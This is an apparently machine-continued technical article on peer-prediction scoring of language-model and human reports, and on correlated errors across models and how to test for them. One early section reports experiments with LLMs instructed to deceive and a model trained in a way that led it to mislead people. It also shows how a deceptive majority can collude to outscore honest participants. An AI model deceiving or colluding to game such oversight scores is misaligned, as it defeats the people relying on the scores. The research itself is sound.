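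The expert's size also affected how well the scores predicted whether individual answers were correct. The participants in this test had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The consistency method in the table is another baseline that needs no answer key.

| Correlation with correctness, by size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
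| Consistency | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Quality judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, possibly because the score rewards unexpected agreement. If the expert gives the right answer a probability of 90%, a participant can score at most ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats by helping it predict that answer. If two participants give the same wrong answer, which the expert considered only 2% likely, each can score up to 3.9 nats. The theorems don't rule this out, because they compare different reports a participant could make on the same question, not the scores of right and wrong answers across questions.

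Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a quality judge's scores worked less well, even with a 7B judge. However, the answers came from four copies of the Llama model, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so the scores came from a mostly honest group.

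The scores might therefore reward only similarity to the majority. To check this, Qiu and colleagues used honest and deceptive versions of three models from different developers, in equal numbers. Smaller experts again identified deception better. The result held in another test with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. These tests make similarity a less likely explanation, although models from different developers can still make the same mistakes.

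The method is weaker when deceptive participants aren't a minority. With four Llama participants and the 7B expert, the deceptive ones scored higher whenever there were two or three. If three participants defend the same false answer, each one's answer helps the expert predict the other two, while the honest participant's answer may help predict none. Scores from a 360M expert still favoured honesty when two of the four were deceptive, but were mixed with three. Even then, participants would on average have scored higher by switching from deception to honesty.

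In conference slides on the method, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a larger and more diverse group to counter collusion, but describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. They have the same reservation about using such a group to address participants' lack of incentive to report something that nobody else knows.

### Errors that the scoring model shares with the writers

The critic, GEM's language model and Qiu and colleagues' expert are all measuring instruments, and ideally their errors would be unrelated to the writers' errors. This is unlikely if the scoring model and both writers learned from the same training data, because the data are then a hidden common factor in the score, even if the two writers work separately.

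The shared data can push the score in either direction. A scoring model may detect a connection more easily when the texts phrase it as the model would. Suppose two human analysts describe the same unusual contract clause in different words, and the first description raises the probability of the second only from 1% to 5%. The pair scores ln 5 = 1.6 nats. If two generated memos repeat a misconception in familiar terms, the probability might rise from 1% to 50%, which scores 3.9 nats. But if the scoring model has also learned the misconception, it may assign it a probability of 40% even without the first memo. The score for a rise to 50% is then only 0.2 nats. The designer can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

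Robertson and Koyejo's peer review results are consistent with a bias of the first kind. The critic's scores averaged 0.82 for real human reviews, 0.90 for faithful generated reviews and 0.89 for low-effort ones. GPT-4o-mini was the critic and had written nearly all the reviews used for comparison. The critic may have responded to patterns in its own model's writing, but the human reviewers may also have raised different points. Xu and colleagues warn of a related problem with GEM, which may unfairly rank GPT-4o highest if every reviewer submits text from GPT-4o.

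Qiu and colleagues measured how often an honest model outscored a deceptive copy of itself, and their results were mixed across pairings of expert and participants. For three of the six participant models, the worst expert was a different model, and for the other three it was the participant model itself. With Mistral 7B participants, for example, a Mistral 7B expert scored the honest copy higher on 53% of questions, while a Qwen expert of the same size did so on 77%.

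A designer can test for this dependence by changing the scoring model. Xu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between GEM scores from an 8B and a 70B model, but both were versions of Llama 3.1. Robertson's 2025 paper replaced GPT-4o-mini with a Llama model as the critic and found a correlation of 0.87. These results suggest that the rankings don't depend much on the peculiarities of one model, but these comparisons can't detect errors that both scoring models learned from the same data.

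A better test uses a small set of texts whose claims the designer has checked. The designer can include pairs that share a correct but unusual point and pairs that share a common misconception, with some of each kind written by people and some generated. If the pairs that share a misconception score higher, or if generated pairs outscore human pairs with just as much in common, the designer should try a different scoring model before using the score to pay or train anyone.

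## What happens to the score when both sources use the same model

Suppose both analysts ask the same language model about each company before reporting to the investor. Their reports are then related through the model as well as through Y, so they are not conditionally independent given Y unless the model is always right. The designer can still compute a score, but it now measures everything the reports have in common, including the model's mistakes.

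### The step that needs independence

Most of Kong and Schoenebeck's proof survives. The mutual information between the sources limits the expected gain however they are related, and the proof needs conditional independence only to show that honest forecasts reach this limit. In general,

K = Σ_y P(y) P(x_A, x_B | y) / (P(x_A) P(x_B)).

Kong and Schoenebeck replace P(x_A, x_B | y) with P(x_A | y) P(x_B | y) to get the designer's formula, Σ_y a(y) b(y) / P(y). If the sources share a model, this replacement is wrong and the formula no longer gives K.

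For example, suppose A and B both pass on the model's forecast, which puts 80% on one answer and is right 80% of the time. Their forecasts always match, so the true K is 2 on every task, but the formula gives 1.36. Each reporter therefore earns log₂ 1.36 = 0.44 bits per task, below the limit of 1 bit. If A reports 100% while B stays at 80%, the formula gives 1.6 and both earn 0.68 bits, so honest forecasting is no longer an equilibrium. If both report 100%, they reach the limit.

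Payments for plain answers, such as the determinant payment, don't use this formula, so their guarantee still formally holds. But the guarantee is only that reporters can't gain by garbling what they observed. The link between their observations and Y comes from conditional independence.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply the determinant payment to language models that check another model's answers. They argue that the checkers run separately, so their reports are "naturally conditionally independent given the underlying truth". Separate runs make the random sampling independent, but a question that misleads one model may still mislead the others. The method raised the strongest listed checker's accuracy from 62.7% to 68.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The checkers' errors therefore can't have been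 identical, but this is a much weaker condition than independence.

### A full bit for copying

If A and B both repeat the model's answer, and the model outputs 0 and 1 equally often, each matching cell of the joint table holds 50% of the tasks. The mutual information is then 1 bit, about ten times the 0.096 bits from honest reporting. The calculation doesn't use the model's accuracy, so the reporters earn the same whether the model is right 80% of the time or 50%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment also rises, from 18 points to 50, and the average determinant payment rises almost eightfold.

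It is also an equilibrium for both reporters to copy the model. Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the reporters' own. If B works honestly, A earns 0.096 bits by working and 0.010 by copying. If B copies, A earns 0.010 bits by working and 1 by copying. A does better by copying once B copies on more than about 21% of tasks. With a model that is right 80% of the time, A scores no lower by copying, even if B works honestly, and saves the effort.

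Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied the same problem in peer grading in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. A student who glances at an essay can see its length, formatting and number of grammatical errors. These features are cheap signals, meaning information that reporters can share with little effort and that may not reflect the truth. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the cheap signal takes no effort to observe, looks the same to everyone and is unrelated to the essay's quality.

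Gao and colleagues proved that if reporters have such a signal, no scheme that uses only the reports and no information about how the signals are distributed can guarantee that honest grading rewards everyone at least as much as every other equilibrium. Such a scheme can't distinguish the signal the designer wants from any other. Earlier guarantees relied on the assumption that each reporter has only one signal per task. A language model's answer is a second signal, and it is usually more tempting to report than an essay's length because it is often right.

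### Trusting agreed answers too much

Partial copying is harder to notice than complete copying, where the reports never differ. Suppose A and B repeat the model's answer on a random half of the tasks and work independently on the rest, with 80% accuracy on both halves. Their error correlation, the correlation between A being wrong and B being wrong, is then 0.5. This is a realistic value, close to the 0.56 reported in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) for judges from three leading developers.

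False agreement means that two sources give the same wrong answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write its frequency in terms of the error rates e_A and e_B and the error correlation ρ:

e_A e_B + ρ √(e_A(1 − e_A) e_B(1 − e_B)).

In the example, the probability that both sources are wrong is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the rate under independence. Both are right on 72% of tasks, so they agree on 84%.

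A designer who assumes the sources are independent and equally accurate solves (2p − 1)² = 0.68 and concludes that each is right 91.2% of the time. They then expect 0.912²/0.84 = 99.1% of the answers the sources agree on to be right, but the true figure is 0.72/0.84 = 85.7%. The table shows the same calculation for other error correlations, with both sources still 80% accurate.

| Error correlation | Agreement | Accuracy inferred | Agreed answers expected to be right | Agreed answers actually right | Score (bits) |
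|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.096 |
| 0.25 | 76% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 89.5% | 0.205 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 91.2% | 99.1% | 85.7% | 0.366 |
| 0.75 | 92% | 95.8% | 99.8% | 82.6% | 0.598 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 1 |

The score rises down the table while the agreed answers become less reliable.

Real panels of models show the same excess of shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language-model judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues also tried a standard method that estimates error rates from agreement by assuming conditional independence. On film reviews, it underestimated false agreement for most pairs of models.

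### Predicting an artefact instead of the truth

Two sources that share training data may both respond to a feature that is unrelated to Y. Suppose both detect whether a company's description reads like a press release, which in this example is unrelated to success. Each is correct 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their results match on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of companies and have 0.547 bits of mutual information.

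The investor wants predictors with two labels. A pair that forecasts success gains 0.096 bits, and a pair that forecasts the press-release style gains 0.547 bits, so training will favour the second pair. Predictors with four labels could capture both success and style and gain 0.643 bits, but most of that would still come from the style. The style loses its advantage only if the sources detect it less than 80% of the time.

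Answer letters provide a real example of such an artefact. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had 24 models answer 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in which questions the models tended to get right together depended on the letter of the correct option rather than the question's content. Much of this came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order.

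Such a preference could easily distort a payment. If two sources always choose option A and see the options in the same shuffled order, both report success whenever "success" is option A. Their reports then share a full bit of information, even if neither source has read anything about the company. Comparing reports across tasks does not remove this effect, or any other shared pattern that varies from task to task. The designer can remove this effect by shuffling the options separately for each source.

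### Corrections that lower the pay

The payment can also discourage the expertise it was meant to elicit. Suppose B copies a model that is right 80% of the time. A sees the model's answer too, but knows the industry well enough to recognize half of the model's errors and never overrules a correct answer. If A reports these corrections, A is right on 90% of tasks but matches B on only 90%, compared with 100% if A had also copied the model.

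| What A reports | A's accuracy | Pay if B copies the model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 80% | 1 |
| The model's answer with half of its errors corrected | 90% | 0.531 |
| The correct answer every time | 100% | 0.278 |

If B instead worked independently, raising A's accuracy from 80% to 90% would increase A's score from 0.096 to 0.173 bits. The shared model reverses this incentive. When A finds an error, reporting the correction raises A's score only if B is more likely than not to make the same correction. Similarly, an ESP Game player who recognizes a woodcock types "bird" because their partner is more likely to type that.

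Results from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggest that there is often expertise the score could miss. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On such questions, a score that rewards what reports have in common would be lowest for the models that were right.

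### How sources come to share errors

Using models from different developers removes some causes of shared error but not others.

| What the sources share | How errors come to coincide | Do different developers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights | One model answers twice | Yes |
| A base model | Both inherit errors from before fine-tuning | Not if both build on the same open model |
| Training data | Both learn the same misconception | No |
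| A teacher model (distillation) | Both learn to imitate its mistakes | Not if both use the same teacher |
| Retrieved documents | Both believe the same false page | No |
| A prompt | The same wording or example misleads both | No |

Sampling one model twice does not produce two independent sources. Suppose a model is always right on 64% of tasks, always wrong on 4%, and chooses at random on the other 32%. It is right 80% of the time. Two separate samples are both wrong on 4% + 8% = 12% of tasks, so their errors again have a correlation of 0.5. If the samples also use the same random seed, they are identical and the correlation is 1.

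In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 samples per question from various models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the samples mostly agreed in 77% of cases, and the answer they agreed on was wrong in 48% of those. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a model's agreement with itself can still indicate which of its answers are right. But sampling the same model again can't correct an error that it keeps repeating.

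*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% on one set of results, but 97% for two Llama models, one of which was apparently built on the other. Training the same base model twice doesn't produce very independent errors either. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

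*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as causes. However, these figures overstate how much the models' mistakes have in common, because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. By this measure, even the errors of the two independent sources in the 80% example have a correlation of 0.64.

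Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so students with different base models can learn the same mistakes. Model names in Chen and colleagues' results suggest that two of the three listed checkers had the same DeepSeek teacher and two had a Qwen base model.

Even two unrelated models can make the same mistake if they search the web and find the same misleading page. Suppose this makes both models wrong on 10% of tasks, and their errors are independent on the rest. If each model is right 80% of the time overall, the correlation between their errors is 0.44.

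**Shared prompts.** Prompts often include worked examples, and Ali found that one model, Llama-3-8B, copied the answer letters from them. Two sources given the same examples could therefore lean towards the same letter. Separate prompts remove this cause of agreement but leave the model's other errors in place. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges and found that adding a new prompt contributed little compared with adding a new model family.

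### Why more tasks do not help

Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both report 1 on 42% of tasks, both report 0 on 42%, and they disagree on 16%. Two independent sources that are each 91.2% accurate would produce the same table. More tasks give the designer a more precise estimate of the table, but don't help the designer tell which explanation is right. From 100 tasks with 84% agreement, a designer who assumes independence would put each source's accuracy between about 87% and 95%. From 10,000 tasks, the range would narrow to between 90.8% and 91.7%, so the designer would be more confident in an estimate that is well above the true 80%.

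*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for panels of judges that score responses. Suppose every judge gives a response 7 out of 10. Its true quality may be 7, or it may be 5 with every judge overrating it by 2 points. The scores and the disagreements between judges are the same in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or a further assumption about the judges' errors.

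Logical consistency checks also can't distinguish shared errors from shared knowledge. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. If two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as if both had judged correctly, because consistency doesn't depend on which claim is true.

Adding sources that use the same model doesn't solve the problem. If three sources all have pairwise error correlations of 0.5, every pair agrees on 84% of tasks, and the three-source formula again estimates each source's accuracy at 91.2%. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates a similar limit for averaging: averaging 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones. Averaging also cuts random noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so the panel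 looks much more reliable than it is.

### Why garbling arguments give no protection

The data processing inequality applies when A's report depends on B's only through what A observed. A reporter who consults the model adds information that the other reporter may also have. Neither Kong and Schoenebeck's 2016 guarantee nor Robertson and Koyejo's guarantee for text covers this case. Copying the model raises the mutual information from 0.096 bits to 1 bit without contradicting the inequality, because the copied answer is not derived from A's own judgement.

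One could restore the inequality by counting the model's answer as part of what each reporter observed. An honest report would then contain both the reporter's own judgement and the model's answer, and a reporter couldn't raise their pay by leaving either out. A memo has room for both. But if the model and both reporters are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the full reports share 1.049 bits, of which 1 bit comes from the model's answer and 0.049 from the reporters' own work. Few reporters would do all that work for 5% more pay, so a remedy has to condition on the model's answer and pay only for the information the reports share beyond it.

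### When copying a model is harmless

A defender of copying can reply that the shared model may be better than the alternatives, and independence has little value if it comes from much weaker sources. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best single model was right on 90.5% of questions, compared with 84.3% for the vote of all 15. Hossain and colleagues found something similar with 11 judges of mixed ability. The 11 judges' errors had a much lower average correlation than those of the three best judges, but their majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%.

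Whether copying does harm depends on what the reporters could have added. If the model and both reporters are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote of the three is right on 89.6% of tasks. If both reporters copy the model, the designer is right on only 80%. When two 80% reporters agree, their reports favor their answer by 16 to 1, so they can't outweigh a model that is right more than 16/17, or 94.1%, of the time. With a model that accurate, copying doesn't reduce the accuracy of the designer's best guess.

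If both sources report the model's answer instead of their own, the designer can't see when they disagree with it. When the model is right 95% of the time and both sources independently disagree with it, the chance that it is right falls to 54%. A designer who can check a few important cases by hand would want to know where this happens.

Copying the model's answers is harmless only if the reporters' own knowledge would not change any decision and the designer counts their matching reports as one report. The designer must also have measured the model's accuracy on tasks with known answers, because the score is 1 bit whether the model is excellent or useless. A designer who knows all this can query the model directly instead of paying the reporters.

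## Measuring and testing for shared errors

Before relying on agreement between two sources, a designer needs to know how often they make the same mistakes. The designer can measure this directly on tasks with known answers. Without known answers, some tests can rule out independence, but none can prove it.

### Counting errors on a labelled sample

Suppose the investor finds 400 companies whose outcomes are already known. A is wrong about 80 of them, B is wrong about 40, and both are wrong about 20. The error rates are therefore 20% and 10%. If the errors were independent, both sources would be wrong about 2% of the companies, but the actual figure is 5%. The error correlation ρ is

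(0.05 − 0.2 × 0.1)/√(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.03/0.12 = 0.25.

Gorbett and colleagues' formula from the previous section reverses this calculation and gives the false agreement rate:

0.02 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.05.

A correlation of 0.25 is higher than it sounds, because the maximum here is 0.67. Even if A repeated all of B's mistakes, it would still make others that B doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of the better source's errors that the other source exposes by disagreeing. Here A exposes 20 of B's 40 errors, or 50%, compared with the 80% expected if their errors were independent.

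The designer should repeat the calculation separately for each correct answer, because conditional independence means that the sources are independent among tasks with the same correct answer. Suppose two sources recognize every success, but each independently misjudges 32% of failures. If 26.5% of the tasks are successes, the error correlation across all tasks is 0.11, even though the sources are independent given the correct answer Y.

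Mistakes in the answer key also look like shared errors. Suppose two independent sources are each right 95% of the time, but the key is wrong on 2% of tasks. Both sources will usually contradict the key on those tasks, which raises their measured error correlation to 0.25. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem in a set of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

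If the errors are independent, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.10 with 100 labelled tasks and 0.05 with 400. A designer who can't get that many labels should use them on tasks where the sources agree. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a 0.5 correlation. A designer who assumes independence and equal accuracy would expect, from how often they agree, less than one mistake in 50 answers they agree on, but would find about seven.

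With three or more sources, the designer should also count how often all of them are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations don't determine this rate. If three sources are each wrong on 20% of tasks and every pair has an error correlation of 0.25, all three could be wrong together on anything from 0% to 8% of tasks. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on 2.1%.

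The labelled tasks should have the same format as the real ones. On each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of Chen's models found the right answer. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly.

### Difficult tasks

Errors can coincide just because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose two sources are always right on the easy half of the tasks, and each is independently wrong 40% of the time on the hard half. Each source is wrong on 20% of all tasks, and both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%. The error correlation is (0.08 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.25, even though neither source copied anything.

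Errors that are correlated because both sources find the same tasks hard still violate conditional independence given Y, and they make agreement just as misleading as copying would at the same correlation. But the remedy is different. Replacing one source won't help if the replacement finds the same tasks hard, but scoring easy and hard tasks separately will, because the errors are independent within each group.

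The designer needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the sources. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used 100 human annotations per item and sorted the items into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed. Shuffling each judge's errors within these groups removes every link between the judges except difficulty. The shuffling reduced the average error correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for humans explained little of the original correlation.

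Inferring difficulty from the models' own answers can give a very different result. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two large sets of benchmark answers with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The correlations between language models shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. But this analysis treats a question as hard if many models get it wrong, so a misconception that all the models share also looks like difficulty. When Jo and colleagues fitted the statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared almost independent. The correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other developers' models.

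Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently complex hidden variable can make any set of sources look independent. They recommend deciding in advance which causes of agreement the analysis may adjust for, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. These adjustments are inappropriate for a designer who will score all tasks together, because the score doesn't include them. Adjusting for task difficulty is still useful for finding out why the sources agree.

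### Matching wrong answers

Difficulty makes sources fail on the same tasks, but difficulty alone doesn't make them give the same wrong answer. On a four-option question, two sources that guess independently among the three wrong options give the same answer a third of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore reports two rates: how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often their answers match when both are wrong.

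A high matching rate is stronger evidence of a common origin, unless one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose one option attracts 70% of people who get the question wrong, and the other two attract 15% each. Independent errors then match 53.5% of the time, whereas a match is certain if one person copied the other. A match on the tempting option favours copying by about 1.4 to 1 (1/0.7), while a match on an unpopular option favours it by almost 7 to 1 (1/0.15), so several matches on unpopular options are hard to explain without copying.

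The way the designer runs the models can also create shared patterns. Ali detected no pattern across questions when drawing one model's answers independently, but did detect one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples. The designer should therefore use a new seed for each question.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Studies of shared errors use different measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

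| Study | Models tested | Tasks | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 71 on the Helm leaderboard, many proprietary | 14,042 four-option questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% (33% by chance) |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 349 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard | 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% (13% by chance) |
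| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine from seven developers | 1,000 pairs of sentences | Error correlation | 0.39 |
| Chen | 15 from nine developers | 200 difficult multiple-choice questions | Error correlation | 0.38 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 568 forecasting questions | Correlation of forecast minus outcome | 0.77 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 | 305 four-option questions | Same wrong option among models that err | 87% |

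**Developer, architecture and accuracy.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used regression to find which pairs of models match most. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the matching rate and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but the matching rate was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Designers who choose the two most accurate models may therefore be choosing two that make the same mistakes.

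Matching wrong answers can reveal that two models aren't independent. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Independent errors couldn't plausibly match on about 3,000 questions, so a designer should count these two models as one source.

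**Nine judges worth two.** The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent judges among k judges, with an average error correlation of ρ, is

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

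Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391 = 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent judges. But the correct answer was defined as the one most annotators chose, and the sample deliberately included many items that divided them, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings.

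**Forecasts.** Every model's error includes the shared outcome, so the average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* should be compared with the 0.64 from the 80% example, not with zero. A better method is to correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which gives zero for both groups in the 80% example.

**Legal questions.** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives no formula for its 87%. If this is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it will be higher than a pairwise rate. When three models fail and two of them match, the share is 67% but only one pair in three matches. Some shared errors arose because a few questions referred to a document that the models didn't have. Models with similar accuracy tended to give similar answers, regardless of developer. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer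 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Chen's results suggest that a different model is still a much better second source than another sample from the same one. Repeated samples from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

### What the reports of two sources can rule out

If Y may have as many values as a source has possible reports, data from two sources alone can never refute conditional independence. Y could be A's report, and the sources are always independent given that report. For yes-or-no reports, Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues (2017) note in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition* that a hidden variable with two values can fit every possible joint table. Two reporters who always copy the same model therefore pass any test of conditional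 independence that uses only their reports.

When the sources have more possible reports than Y has values, the rank of their joint table can be used to test whether they are independent given Y. A table for two unrelated variables has rank 1, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row. *Likelihood Geometry* (2013) gives the example of a survey in which watching football on television appears to be related to hair loss, though the two are unrelated among men alone or women alone. The full table is the sum of one rank-1 table for each sex, so its rank is at most 2. Likewise, if two sources are independent given Y, their joint table is the sum of one rank-1 table for each value of Y, so its rank can't exceed the number of values.

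*Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models* (Zjawin, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2021) gives a table that fails this test. Two variables with three possible values each never take the same value, and the six remaining combinations are equally likely. The table has rank 3, so no hidden variable with two values can explain it.

For the investor, suppose A and B each rate companies low, medium or high. Successes get these ratings with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and failures with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Half of the companies succeed. If the sources are independent given whether a company succeeds, the joint table has rank 2, so its determinant is zero. Suppose instead that both sources copy a language model's rating on the same random 20% of companies, and the model gives each rating as often as they do. The determinant rises to 0.0036. With 400 companies, an estimate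 from independent sources would have a standard error of about 0.0007, so the test would probably detect the copying.

This makes three-level ratings useful in a pilot, even though the determinant payment works only with two answers when Y has two values. Random variation gives almost every estimated table full rank, so the designer needs a formal test, such as the one in *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023). If a table fails the test, the sources share something besides Y, but this could be difficulty rather than copying. If the designer has recorded a likely cause, such as the sex of the chief executive, they can use Zjawin and colleagues' method to run the same test within each group.

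### Equations for four sources

With more sources, yes-or-no answers can be used to test whether the sources are independent given Y. According to Allman and colleagues, this independence imposes inequalities, but no equations, on the answers of three sources when Y has two values. If each source gives the two answers equally often, and A agrees with B and with C on 90% of tasks but B and C agree on only 80%, the three-source formula puts A's accuracy at 102%, so no two-valued Y can make the sources conditionally independent.

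Four sources must also satisfy equations. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, use the fact that the covariance of two conditionally independent sources is the product of one number for each source. The four sources A, B, C and D can form two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two covariances must give the same result each time:

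AB × CD = AC × BD = AD × BC.

Suppose all four sources are right 80% of the time and both answers are equally common. With reports coded as +1 and −1, the covariance is 0.36 between two sources with independent errors and 0.68 between two sources with an error correlation of 0.5.

| Sources with shared errors | AB × CD | AC × BD | AD × BC | Do the equations hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 | Yes |
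| C and D | 0.245 | 0.130 | 0.130 | No |
| A with B, and C with D | 0.462 | 0.130 | 0.130 | No |
| B, C and D | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | Yes |
| All four | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.462 | Yes |

The test misses the worst cases, in which three or four of the sources share a model. It also doesn't show whether the high product in the second row comes from A and B or from C and D. Adding a fifth independent source, E, identifies the pair. CD × AE will still be higher than AC × DE, but AB × CE will equal AC × BE, so the dependent pair is C and D.

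With many sources, Jaffe and colleagues score each pair by adding up the violations that involve it. They applied this score to 124 programs that detect cancer mutations in DNA, and a high score reliably identified pairs that were dependent given the correct answers. On one data set, the combined prediction had an error of 2.3% with a method that assumed independence and 1.8% with one that accounted for the dependent groups.

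### The consistency floor

Contradictions can reveal shared errors without labels or any assumption about independence. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about two opposite claims, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the false agreement rate.

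In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten, so the false agreement rate is 10%. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. The floor excludes the other four because at least one model rejects the true claim in each.

The floor therefore provides little information about models that rarely contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The floor accounted for 71–98% of the false agreement in the models' answers, but largely because the models tended to answer yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this, it accounted for 30–78%. A floor of zero is not evidence of independence. The floor can also be too high if some pairs contain two true claims or two false ones, so the designer should check a sample of the pairs by hand.

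### Models from different families

Pairing models from different families is a common precaution against false agreement, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with probes, simple classifiers that predict a model's judgement from its internal activations.

| Type of probe | Error correlation within / across families | False agreement within / across families |
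|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.36 / 0.26 | 9.8% / 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 / 0.35 | 8.4% / 8.9% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement, and the rest depends on the error rates. Two of the five families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate, which raised the rate of false agreement across families. Without those two models, the second probe's rates within and across families were both 8.4%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a pair is much more informative than knowing its families.

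According to the false agreement formula, a designer can reduce false agreement by making the sources' errors less correlated or by using a more accurate source. If two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one of them with a source that is wrong 15% of the time, while the correlation stays at 0.36, lowers it to 8.1%.

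### A checklist

The unlabelled tests require few resources and can rule out a bad pair of sources early. If a pair passes, the designer still needs to test it on a labelled sample before using the sources' agreement to set payments or train models.

| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
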